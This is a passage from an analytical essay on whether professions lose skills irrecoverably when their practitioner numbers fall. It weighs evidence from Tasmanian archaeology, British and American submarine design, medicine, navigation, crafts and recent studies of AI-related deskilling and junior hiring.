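Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that the Tasmanian losses don't fit the model. Bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. If the small population had caused the Tasmanians to lose difficult skills first, the canoes should have disappeared before the bone points.

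Henrich lists more losses, including fishing gear and cold-weather clothing, but says the Tasmanians may never have had some of these. He also suggests that they used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so the tools and the clothing may have disappeared together. In their 2016 reply, Henrich and colleagues leave the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and say that little in the theory depends on it. Even if that is true, the best-known example of a society losing skills through small numbers is weak evidence that this ever happened.

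Comparisons between societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, such as the risk of food shortage. Only two, both of food-producing societies, supported an effect of population size. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) also found, in 40 farming and herding groups, that larger populations had more varied and complex tools and that the risk of food shortage didn't explain this. Read argues in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that models like Henrich's contradict the data on hunter-gatherers.

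Henrich and colleagues reply that several of the negative studies share much of their data and measure the wrong population. The theory concerns everyone who shares knowledge, which may be far more people than live in one community. One dataset treats nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, though Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. The population counts are also doubtful. For one Californian people, the source behind most of the negative results gives 360, and another gives 3,900.

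This is a good reason to distrust the negative results, but it also makes the theory hard to test. A ministry would have the same difficulty with a modern profession, because a register of licensed engineers doesn't record who learns from whom.

The two sides also disagree about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies in which people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. If everyone learned only this way, group size would have no effect. Henrich and colleagues reply that people usually learn from their parents first and later copy others who do better. In Henrich's model, the critical number stays the same even if only a few people copy the best practitioner.

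That result holds only if people who learn from their parents lose no skill on average. If they copied as imperfectly as everyone else, roughly only those who learn from the best would count towards the critical number. If half of learners learned from their parents and half from the best, a skill with a ratio of 6 would then need about 450 people instead of 230. Many juniors in modern professions learn from whoever happens to be on their ward or in their office, so a profession may need considerably more people than the formula gives.

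### How far records can replace practitioners

Modern professions have textbooks, video and schools, which the Tasmanians lacked. A case from Tonga suggests that even a poor record can help people recover a skill. Henrich and colleagues describe a weaving technique that impressed Captain Cook's expedition and disappeared after European contact. Weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen. A researcher named Bell then studied women who were learning the technique and used their work to estimate α and β. The estimates suggested that the skill could easily decline again if the instructors weren't good enough.

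In Henrich's model, a good record makes copying more accurate, which greatly reduces the number of practitioners a skill needs to survive. If better teaching material reduces α by a quarter, a skill with a ratio of 8 drops to 6 and needs 230 people instead of 1,670. If it halves α, the skill needs about 31.

A record also remains after the practitioner has died. Suppose 100 people practise a skill with a ratio of 8, with β still at 10 points. Without records, the best practitioner in each generation scores on average 28 points below the best of the previous one, and these losses add up. If everyone can learn from a recording of the best practitioner who ever lived, and can learn as much from it as they would have from that person, the best in each generation still scores on average 28 points lower, but always relative to that same practitioner, so the losses don't add up. The skill settles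 at a lower level and no longer has a collapse threshold.

How well a recording can teach a skill depends on how much of the skill is tacit. Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson tested a simple version of this question in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*. Some participants saw only finished knots, some also saw pictures of the steps, and some could also work with a person who had mastered the knot. The live teacher made no difference for simple knots but helped people tie the most complex ones. Records may therefore offer the least protection to the skills that need the most practitioners to survive.

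Evidence from cities supports the same conclusion. Henrich and colleagues cite studies in which larger cities produce more patents and employ more inventors, even though products and documents travel everywhere. They attribute this partly to know-how that people can't write down. They acknowledge that specialisation also contributes, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the effect comes from tacit knowledge.

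Learners can also draw on people outside their own institution. According to The Living Library, Muthukrishna's team suggests that companies give newcomers several mentors instead of one, and that the internet gives people access to far more people to learn from. A country with 100 practitioners might keep a skill that needs 1,670 if they learn regularly from colleagues abroad. But this won't work if those colleagues delegate the same work to AI at the same time, which is likely if every country can buy the same systems.

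An AI tutor can answer questions and correct a learner's attempts, so it might provide some of what the live teacher provided in the knot experiment. Adding a group of learners with an AI tutor to that experiment would be an inexpensive first test. In Henrich's model, though, a tutor that gives everyone the same method reduces both α and β, the variation that produces exceptional practitioners. If both fall by a quarter, the ratio of α to β stays the same, and so does the critical number of practitioners.

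Juniors who learn to work the way an AI tutor does may also learn its mistakes, which they would later have to catch as overseers.

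## Comparing with professions that shrank before AI

Some professions lost most of their work long before AI, because a government stopped ordering something, a medical trial changed doctors' minds or a machine took over. There are good records of what happened next in some of these professions. The best are on nuclear submarine design, because two governments paid researchers to work out how many designers to keep while there were no new submarines to design.

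### The case for keeping 200 British submarine designers

Britain designs and builds its nuclear submarines at one shipyard, in Barrow-in-Furness. New classes used to come every eight to ten years, so designers could move straight from one to the next. Then 16 years passed between the first Vanguard-class submarine and the first Astute-class submarine. Engineers left for other industries, and newcomers saw little future in the trade.

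In *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base* (2005), RAND, a research organisation, advised the Ministry of Defence to keep a permanent core of about 200 designers, engineers and draughtsmen, at a cost of about £15 million a year. To estimate how many people each specialism needed, RAND interviewed people who had worked on earlier submarines, consulted two American shipyards and looked at data from past programmes. Some specialisms needed only a few people, while marine engineering and systems engineering needed about two dozen each.

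Designing a new class of missile submarine would take about 750 designers at the peak, six years in. The core group would lead the rest, many of whom would come from surface ships or from outside the industry. It takes 10 to 15 years to develop someone who can lead a submarine design, so the ministry could not put off training leaders until it placed an order.

The figure of 200 is therefore a judgement about how small a team can be and still grow in time for the next job. RAND did not test what would happen to a team of 100. It expected that a lost design base could be rebuilt, but that this would take several years and a lot of money.

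Paying 200 people would not have preserved their skill unless they also had suitable work. Updating an existing submarine mostly involves electronics and rarely the hull. Studies of possible future submarines occupy only 25 to 50 people, who never find out whether their design could be built. RAND concluded that all the available stopgaps combined might not provide enough of the right work. A profession that keeps people on the payroll in case AI fails would also have difficulty finding them enough of the right work.

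### What the American figures minimise

Two years later, RAND studied the same problem for the US Navy in *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), this time with a simulation. Designers in the model retire, resign or lose their jobs, and the yards can replace them only by hiring people who take years to become fully productive. The next design in the model starts in 2014 and takes 15 years and 35 million hours of work, about the same as the Virginia class. RAND compared two ways to handle the gap between designs: letting the workforce shrink to match the remaining work, or keeping extra people.

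The cheapest option was to keep a design team of about 800 people if the Electric Boat yard designed the next submarine, or about 1,050 if Newport News did. The Navy would need only one of these teams. Both figures include the people the yards needed anyway for their remaining work, according to *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007), a summary of the study. Electric Boat always needed at least about 400 people for that work.

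| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if the yard keeps nobody extra | 3 years | 7 years |
| Cheapest number to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of the extra people during the gap | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Total cost if the yard keeps them | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Total cost if it keeps nobody extra | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |

These numbers minimise cost. The fewer people a yard keeps, the later the next submarine arrives and the more it costs, but the yard can always design it. At Electric Boat, keeping any number of extra people up to about 1,400 was cheaper than keeping none.

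However, the simulation could not have shown a collapse threshold, because RAND assumed that the yards could rebuild their workforce "regardless of how low" it fell. The smooth rise in cost is therefore not evidence that submarine design has no threshold.

The cheapest number of people to keep also depends on the size of the next job. If the next submarine took 30% more work than the Virginia class, Electric Boat should keep about 1,000 people instead of 800. The British design would have taken about 11 million hours, a third of the American figure, and the recommended British core was also smaller, at a fifth to a quarter the size of the American one. Henrich's critical number, by contrast, would not change with the size of the next order.

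The savings also depend heavily on the assumption that each 1% of delay adds 1% to the cost. RAND based this on four submarine programmes, in which costs grew between 0.9 and 2 times as fast as schedules. If the penalty applies to the whole labour cost, then without it doing nothing at Electric Boat would cost about $3.25 billion instead of $3.9 billion, less than the cost of keeping 800 people. The main reason to keep a core of designers is therefore to avoid delay. A hospital or court that could not wait three years for its experts to return would have a stronger reason to keep them than a navy with old submarines still in service.

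Both yards also told the researchers that designers who spend more than a year supporting existing submarines start to get worse at designing new ones. The researchers therefore did not count these designers as teachers for the next design in their model, which may be too cautious. But if the yards are right, people who mostly check and amend finished work can lose the ability to produce it, even though they use the same software and have the same job title.

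RAND found that starting the next design in 2009 and spreading the same amount of work over 20 years would be cheaper for the Navy than paying for spare designers. This would save a further 17% at Electric Boat and 22% at Newport News, because the designers would do useful work throughout the gap. But parts of the design might be out of date by the time the submarine went to sea.

An earlier RAND study of 11 aircraft programmes, described in the 2007 study, gives some evidence on real restarts. After production stopped, manufacturers took 10 to 40 months from the restart to deliver an aircraft. The first one took more hours to build than the last one before the stop, but fewer than the first one ever built, so the manufacturers had lost only part of what they had learned. Production workers need only three or four years to mature, though, so a design team may take much longer to recover.

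### What the gap did to the Astute submarines

Britain had already lost many of its submarine designers by the time RAND gave its advice in 2005. The Astute submarine programme was late and over budget, and the gap in design expertise was an obvious possible cause. But the researchers cautioned that its effect would be difficult to separate from those of other causes, and that it was too early to try.

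In *Learning from Experience, Volume III* (2011), RAND went further and concluded that design and building skills had atrophied during the gap and that this made the submarines costlier and slower to build. Employment at Barrow had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers had also retired or changed careers, and those who remained were splitting their time between the Astute and two kinds of surface ship. Many suppliers had left the industry too.

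Much of the lost knowledge was tacit. Barrow's old drawings had little detail, and craftsmen had relied on years of experience to work out how to build from them. New design software produced drawings with step-by-step instructions, which might have made up for some of the missing experience, but at first they mostly confused the workers, who weren't used to building that way.

By 2009 the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price, and the first submarine was 57 months late. The later assessment doesn't estimate how much of the overrun and delay the gap caused. The main contractor had also never designed a submarine. The design software needed extensive changes to suit submarines, and construction began when few drawings were ready.

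The original price was also unrealistic. During negotiations, the allowance for unexpected problems shrank from £451 million to £133 million. That £318 million cut equals almost a quarter of the overrun, so part of the overrun reflects bad forecasting rather than lost skill. RAND concluded that the ministry should have anticipated the cost of rebuilding, not necessarily that it should have avoided the gap.

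By a rough calculation, funding a core of designers could have been worthwhile even if the gap was a minor cause of the overrun. Ten years at £15 million a year comes to £150 million, so the core would have paid for itself by preventing a ninth of the overrun. This ignores inflation and assumes the core would have had enough real work to stay proficient.

The ministry had also cut its own experts. The Royal Corps of Naval Constructors, which supplied many of them, stopped recruiting, and the ministry's staff at the yard fell from about 50 to four. The plan was for the contractor to take responsibility while the ministry watched from a distance. As a result, the extent of the trouble became clear only in August 2002, more than five years after the contract was signed. This is the part of the Astute story closest to a loss of oversight capacity, because the ministry had handed over the work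 and also got rid of the people who could tell that it was going badly.

The skill did return. In 2003 the ministry asked Electric Boat for help, and the company assigned about 100 designers and managers to the project. Around a dozen worked at Barrow, and the others sent drawings from the United States over a secure link. They set up the design software, taught the yard newer building methods and helped write an overall plan. An Electric Boat employee eventually ran the whole project. The ministry also rebuilt its own staff at the yard to more than 30 people. HMS Astute joined the Royal Navy in 2010.

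Since then Britain has paid to avoid another gap. The National Audit Office found in *Ministry of Defence The Major Projects Report 2011* that the ministry had slowed the Astute programme, partly to keep the yard busy until the next class and partly to save money in the short term. The slowdown added £200 million to the cost and delayed the submarines by an average of 28 months. Pung, Smallman and colleagues (2008) had already warned in *Sustaining Key Skills in the UK Naval Industry* that the naval programme would probably have to change to sustain design and engineering skills.

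Recovery has been slow. Scott, in *UK submarine production faces uphill climb*, describes the quarter-century before 2026 as difficult and lists losses of skill in everything from design to final testing. In *Submarine skills for the future*, BAE Systems announced a £25 million academy at Barrow to train almost 9,000 employees, including nearly 800 apprentices. The yard is now building the Dreadnought class of missile submarines, and the first is due in the early 2030s (BAE Systems, *Major contract funds new nuclear deterrent submarines*, 2026). Defence Online (2026) reports that productivity at the yard has risen by 40% in three years. A determined government with a guaranteed order book could thus rebuild a badly depleted profession, but it took decades.

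### Two medical skills that ran short of cases

Doctors can't practise on patients at will. In a breech birth, the baby comes out bottom or feet first. In 2000 the Term Breech Trial, which covered 2,088 women in 26 countries, found that the baby died or suffered serious harm in 5.0% of planned vaginal births and 1.6% of planned caesareans. Within two months, the share of Dutch breech babies born by caesarean rose from 50% to 80%.

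Trainees ran short of vaginal breech births to learn from, although nobody abolished the training. A hospital with 100 breech births a year would have gone from delivering 50 of them vaginally to 20. If ten trainees shared those births, each would have attended two a year instead of five. The hospital would still have needed the skill, because some women arrive too far into labour for a caesarean.

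Later evidence made the case for the change less clear. When researchers followed up some of the children in the trial at age two, they found no difference in deaths or developmental delay. Many hospitals in France and Belgium had continued to plan vaginal breech births. PREMODA, a study of 8,105 women there, found in 2006 that with careful selection and monitoring, these births were about as safe for the baby as planned caesareans. In 2009 Canada's society of obstetricians again supported vaginal birth for suitable women and called for more training.

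By then, many younger doctors had seen few vaginal breech births. The skill has returned in some hospitals, often with help from clinicians elsewhere who had kept it, but caesareans remain the usual choice in many countries. Patients bear part of the risk of rebuilding the skill. Deaths among Dutch breech babies roughly halved after the switch to caesareans, so a hospital that wants its staff to relearn vaginal breech birth has to show that it can do so without deaths rising again.

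Open surgery on the aorta declined because surgeons gained a better tool. They used to repair an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, by opening the abdomen and sewing in a graft. Now they can usually insert a graft through an artery in the groin. According to Dua and colleagues (2014), open repairs in the United States fell from about 43,000 in 2000 to about 10,000 in 2010. They forecast that trainees would soon do only a few open repairs each.

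The cases that still need open surgery tend to be difficult, so trainees have lost the easier operations they would have learned on. The newer method also creates a need for open surgery, because surgeons sometimes have to remove a failed graft through an open operation, which is harder than an open repair would have been in the first place. A British trial that followed patients for up to 15 years found more deaths after the eighth year among those who had received the newer graft, partly because some aneurysms later burst.

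Open aortic surgery has become rarer without disappearing. If 200 surgeons finished training each year, 10,000 operations would give each of them 50. Trainees are short of practice largely because the operations are scattered across many hospitals and don't all involve a trainee. Britain has moved aortic surgery into fewer and larger centres, which concentrates the practice but makes some patients travel further.

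### Why the US Navy could restore navigation by the stars

The US Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning made it seem unnecessary, and the Navy dropped its remaining celestial navigation training for officers in 2006. The Navy then came to worry that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system, so it brought the subject back for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Academy followed in 2015.

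Restoring the lessons was easy compared with rebuilding a submarine yard. The Academy began with about three hours of teaching, enough to teach the principles but not to make students proficient. The method was in textbooks, and the government had never stopped publishing the tables of star positions. A learner could check each result against the satellite system within seconds. The US Merchant Marine Academy had taught the subject throughout, because officers on merchant ships needed it for their licences. Many older naval officers had learned it too, since the Navy's gap in teaching it was much shorter than a career.

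This is probably the easiest kind of skill to recover, because one person can learn it alone from good records and get immediate feedback. An overseer judging whether an AI system's legal advice or bridge design is sound has none of these advantages to the same degree.

### Small crafts that persist

Some skills survive for decades with very few practitioners. Heritage Crafts, a British charity, has published a Red List of endangered crafts since 2017, most recently in 2025. The list classes a craft as viable if it has enough makers to pass on the skill, and as endangered if it has enough makers but its future is in serious doubt. A critically endangered craft is at serious risk of dying out in Britain, for example because it has few makers and no trainees. A craft is extinct once nobody practises it professionally. None of these definitions sets a minimum number of makers.

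More than half of the crafts on the Heritage Crafts list are endangered or critically endangered, but few have become extinct. Extinct crafts can also be revived. The list classed sieve and riddle making as extinct in 2017, then as critically endangered in 2019 after a new maker took it up.

A craft can survive with only a few practitioners because one person can usually master all of it, earn a living from a few loyal customers and teach an apprentice. It doesn't need an examining board or a team of specialists. Small numbers alone therefore don't cause a collapse. But submarine design needs about 18 specialisms at once, so a handful of remaining designers would be much less useful.

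A craft's survival is also weak evidence of how well its makers work. Their small number doesn't matter much either, because five sieve makers may be able to supply everyone who wants a handmade sieve, while five radiologists couldn't check a country's scans.

### Missing failures and borrowed teachers

The recorded cases are a biased sample. Governments study a lost skill when they want it back, and journalists are more likely to report a revival than a skill that nobody tried to revive. Surviving crafts are even more misleading. Suppose 100 crafts each shrink to ten makers, and half of them die out within 20 years. Someone who surveyed the crafts at the end would find the 50 survivors and might conclude that ten makers are enough to keep a craft alive.

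The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because navies commission studies when they are worried and rarely study gaps that caused no trouble. A fairer test would choose professions when they first fall below a certain size and follow all of them. Successive editions of the Red List make this possible for crafts. A researcher could count how many of the crafts listed as critically endangered in 2017 have since died out, stabilised or grown.

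In each revival, a minority had kept practising the skill while others gave it up, which made recovery easier for everyone. Barrow borrowed designers from Electric Boat, hospitals could learn breech birth from colleagues who had never stopped, and the US Navy could draw on the merchant fleet's example. This is good evidence for partial restraint, though none of these groups kept practising for the sake of the others. Electric Boat had American submarines to design, and merchant officers needed their licences.

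None of these cases shows a revival without such help, so they can't rule out a collapse threshold for a skill that disappears everywhere at about the same time. Outside help can also run out quickly, as RAND's American study illustrates. Britain could call on Electric Boat in 2003 because the yard was still designing the Virginia class. Four years later, Electric Boat was approaching a gap of its own, with no new submarine to design.

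## Reading the evidence from the AI period

Capable general-purpose AI has been in wide use for about four years, far too short a time for a profession to run out of experts. So far, researchers can measure how people perform once the tool is taken away and how many beginners firms still hire. Both measures would worsen early in any decline, whether or not a collapse threshold existed later in it.

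### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared this rate at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others, and the comparison includes only examinations done without it.

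The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

But the centres also got busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may miss more whether or not they use AI. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either relying on the software had weakened their own detection by more than the software added, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the heavier workload made doctors miss more. Detection rates also fell most at the centres that started with the highest rates, which could partly be a return to normal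 after a quarter that was high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mostly small ones.

A Norwegian trial studied how doctors perform after they stop using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

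| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If that explains the difference in results, the Polish doctors had started looking less carefully rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

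The Norwegian result is weaker than it sounds, though. The software never helped the experienced doctors, so they may not have relied on it. The margin of error also allows for a fall from 28% to about 23% in that group, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats this as reassuring, but doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

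### Students, pilots and the trials of 2026

The best-known experiment on learners was at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Bastani and colleagues divided nearly 1,000 pupils into three groups for four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, one with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and one with a version that withheld solutions. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then did 17% worse than the textbook group in an exam without AI. Pupils who used the restricted version did not do worse than the textbook group.

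These pupils had learned less than the others, which is different from losing a skill they once had. For the training pipeline, learning less may be more worrying than forgetting. But Park and colleagues use the 17% to calculate how fast people forget, and comparing these pupils with others doesn't measure that.

Park and colleagues have a similar problem with their evidence on pilots, whose autopilots raised the same worry long before generative AI. They cite a 2014 study by Casner and Schooler in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, and count this as a 38% loss of skill. A much smaller loss could produce the same failure rate. Suppose pilots' scores typically differ from the average by 5 points and the pass mark is 70. If the average is 82, almost everyone passes. If it falls 13% to 71.5, then 38% fail. They also write that pilots kept their hand-flying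 skills, yet one paper they cite for this, by Haslbeck and Hoermann, has a title stating that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. US regulators were concerned enough about skill loss to recommend more manual flying in 2013.

The newest trials mostly last minutes or hours, and their results disagree. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 problems with or without AI, then tried a few more without it. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the later problems and gave up more often. The measured gap may be too large, because the researchers removed people who couldn't do basic fractions, and AI users could pass that check with the AI's answers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86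 for those who hadn't asked. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

Other trials found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI to work out the cause of a problem did no worse on later questions without it, and those with less education did slightly better. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several such experiments, including one by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library. It concludes that these results don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

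AI's effect on people's confidence may matter as much for oversight as its effect on their scores. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with AI help finished a game holding 27 of 64 discs on average, against 22 for people without it. Once the help was gone, they had no reliable advantage but still rated their own success more highly. *The Capability Transfer* describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro with 3,132 participants, in which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. When the advice appeared automatically, the share of answers in which people admitted they didn't know fell from 35% to 1%. In the versions without a reward for accuracy, people with AI were right a third as often as people without it and more than twice as confident. It remains untested whether people defer this much to advice that is usually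 right, which is the kind most overseers will receive.

### What a forgetting rate can't reveal

Park and colleagues estimate a forgetting rate of about 2% a week from the Polish result by drawing an exponential curve through two figures, one from before the software and one from after it. If the curve continued for a year, the doctors would find adenomas in about 10% of patients. But the two figures would also fit if the doctors became less careful in the first week and their detection rate then stayed at 22.4%.

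A longer study could settle that question and still miss a threshold. In Battu's equation, people at full capacity can't gain any more, so their capacity at first falls at the rate ρ × (1 − s), the depreciation rate times the missing practice. The exponent, which determines whether there is a tipping point, doesn't affect this initial rate. A profession heading for collapse therefore declines as fast at first as one heading for a stable lower level. Three-month studies of experienced doctors cover this early part of the decline.

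Three months is also too short for some corrections to happen. *The Capability Transfer* points out that doctors may learn of a missed adenoma only when the patient later develops cancer. A doctor who then looks more carefully would stop the decline, but a study that ended earlier would not record that correction.

### Fewer junior jobs

The hiring figures are more direct evidence about the training pipeline. *The Capability Transfer* summarises a study of US payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people, and pay changed little.

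Hosseini and Lichtinger found a similar pattern in data on 65 million workers at 280,000 firms, according to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026). Firms that adopted generative AI cut junior hiring compared with firms that didn't, but few juniors lost their jobs and senior employment mostly held steady. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that expects a few financially difficult years might both buy AI and freeze hiring for that reason.

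Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause other than AI. The European Central Bank attributes the weak market for young workers in the euro area to the business cycle, and the OECD considers the role of language models limited.

The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. The headcount finding offers little reassurance, because under the baseline formula, a profession that cut its recruitment by 19% all at once would be only about 2% smaller after three and a half years.

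In the one-school example, a 19% shortfall would also leave 810 entrants a year, about twice the minimum of 400 that the school needs. So although the payroll figures are good evidence that AI may be reducing the supply of future experts in some occupations, they provide almost no evidence about what would happen if that supply fell much further.

Some firms are increasing entry-level hiring instead. IBM announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure its supply of senior staff. It also moved the jobs away from coding and towards work with customers. Whether the new recruits learn to check an AI system's code depends on how much code they still write. Entry-level jobs also don't always go to beginners. The job site Indeed found in May 2026 that 30% of applications for such jobs came from people with more than ten years' experience.

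Young people may leave a field before its jobs disappear. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October. This resembles the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though the people most worried about AI may have been the most willing to answer. Applications to doctoral programmes over the next few years will be a better guide to whether young people act on this worry.

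### The decline of public knowledge sites

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, comes closest to outright collapse. *The Capability Transfer* reports that the site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models and sped up after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

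A fall of more than 99% can happen without a tipping point. The number of questions fell by 78% in the year to December 2025. If that rate had continued, the site would have received about 1,600 questions in July, which is close to the actual figure. Programmers switching to AI independently of one another can produce a steady percentage decline like this. Each departure probably does make others somewhat more likely to leave, since people stop asking where nobody answers, but two monthly totals aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations. The totals also don't measure how much programmers still know.

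*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) models a shared archive, the AI trained on it, and the people who learn from both. In its simulations, all three decline together when AI adds more material than people do and people learn more from AI than from the archive. Stricter checks on new material can prevent this.

The paper fits part of its model to Wikipedia data from the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after. The estimated contribution per active editor falls from 0.70 to 0.22, while the estimated AI contribution rises from almost nothing to 0.96. The paper interprets this as AI partly replacing human work. But it has no count of AI-written pages and uses Wikipedia's page views as a proxy for demand for AI. Anything that weakened the link between the number of editors and the number of new pages after 2022 could give a similar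 result. The paper also fits only the equation for the growth of the archive, not the equation for human skill, on which the collapse depends.

### Fitting a threshold model to school scores

Park and colleagues made the most direct attempt to check a threshold model against a whole population. They used mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, and treated the spread of smartphones and mobile internet as a proxy for delegation to AI. The OECD average score fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022.

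Their equation accounts for 92% of the variation in the seven averages, compared with 88% for a smooth S-shaped decline and 82% for a straight line. The S-shaped decline scores 1.7 points worse than their equation on the AIC, a standard score for comparing models, but statisticians usually regard a gap of less than two as too small to choose between models. Their equation also uses the smartphone figures, while the straight line uses only the date.

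Seven averages were too few to determine the learning rate, so Park and colleagues added data from 15 countries, making 102 scores. Internet use ranged from 2% in Indonesia in 2003 to 97% in Sweden. Their equation now accounts for 94.6% of the variation, compared with 98.1% for a separate straight line for each country and 96.1% for an exponential decline. They prefer their own equation because it has three adjustable numbers, against 30 for the lines and 16 for the exponential. It has the lowest, and therefore best, score on the BIC, which penalises each adjustable number. It scores 521, the lines 541 and the exponential 547.

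The count of three omits the equation's starting levels, one for each of the 15 countries. The exponential also needs 15 starting levels, and its score includes a penalty for them. Applying the same penalty to the equation would add about 69 points to its score and bring it to roughly 590, the worst of the three models. Choosing the starting levels that best fit the data would offset some of that increase. A simple smooth model that also uses internet figures would be a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't test one.

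Even a perfect fit would provide little evidence about a threshold. In the model, the jump happens because people delegate more as their skill falls. Park and colleagues took internet use as given and fitted only the equation for capability, so the PISA data don't test whether falling skill leads people to delegate more.

The data also ends too early to show what happens at the threshold. By the paper's own measure, AI reached it in March 2023, after the last scores. On the model's scale from 0 to 1, the OECD average fell only from 0.64 to 0.60 over the whole period, and data from such a gradual decline can't show whether a collapse would follow.

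With the fitted learning rate of 0.013 and forgetting rate of 0.004, forgetting outpaces learning at every level of skill once internet use passes about 76%. Sweden is well above that, so the model predicts that its pupils' mathematical ability will eventually shrink to almost nothing. Few people would accept this forecast, but a forecast of collapse under AI rests on the same extrapolation.

Park and colleagues mention the pandemic, curriculum reforms and changes in the population as other possible explanations for the fall in scores. They reply that scores were already falling before the pandemic, from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018, but 17 of the 28 points were lost in the next four years, which included the pandemic. They add that any rival cause would have to correlate with internet use across 15 countries, but national income does. Richer countries had more internet use and started with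 higher scores, so they had less room to improve than countries such as Indonesia and Turkey, which started with low scores. Phones may also have distracted pupils without doing any of their mathematics for them.

### Observations that could reveal a threshold

Park and colleagues propose withdrawing AI and watching whether skill returns. The Norwegian trial did this on a small scale, but its doctors had lost little or no skill, and in every model, people recover from a small loss. In Battu's model, with an exponent of 2 and practice restored to 0.6, the tipping point is at a capacity of 0.21. A useful test would therefore need departments that have lost most of their unaided skill. No hospital should cause such a loss for an experiment, but some departments will probably lose that much skill anyway, and researchers could be ready to measure them when an AI contract ends or a system fails.

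A hospital group running such a test would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a recovery from 22.4% to 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors switch between working with and without AI. These would separate the effect of AI from the effects of waiting lists and other changes that make the Polish figures hard to interpret.

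Training programmes of different sizes offer a second kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on AI. Suppose a programme with 20 trainees produces 18 competent graduates, and then a budget cut halves its intake. If the number of graduates falls in proportion, it will produce nine. If it produces only six, smaller groups train people less well, and further cuts will do more damage than the last. A sudden drop below a certain size, repeated across many programmes, would be good evidence of a minimum. Following the same programme through a change in size is more reliable than comparing large and small programmes at a single moment, because small ones are often in places that find it hard to attract good teachers.

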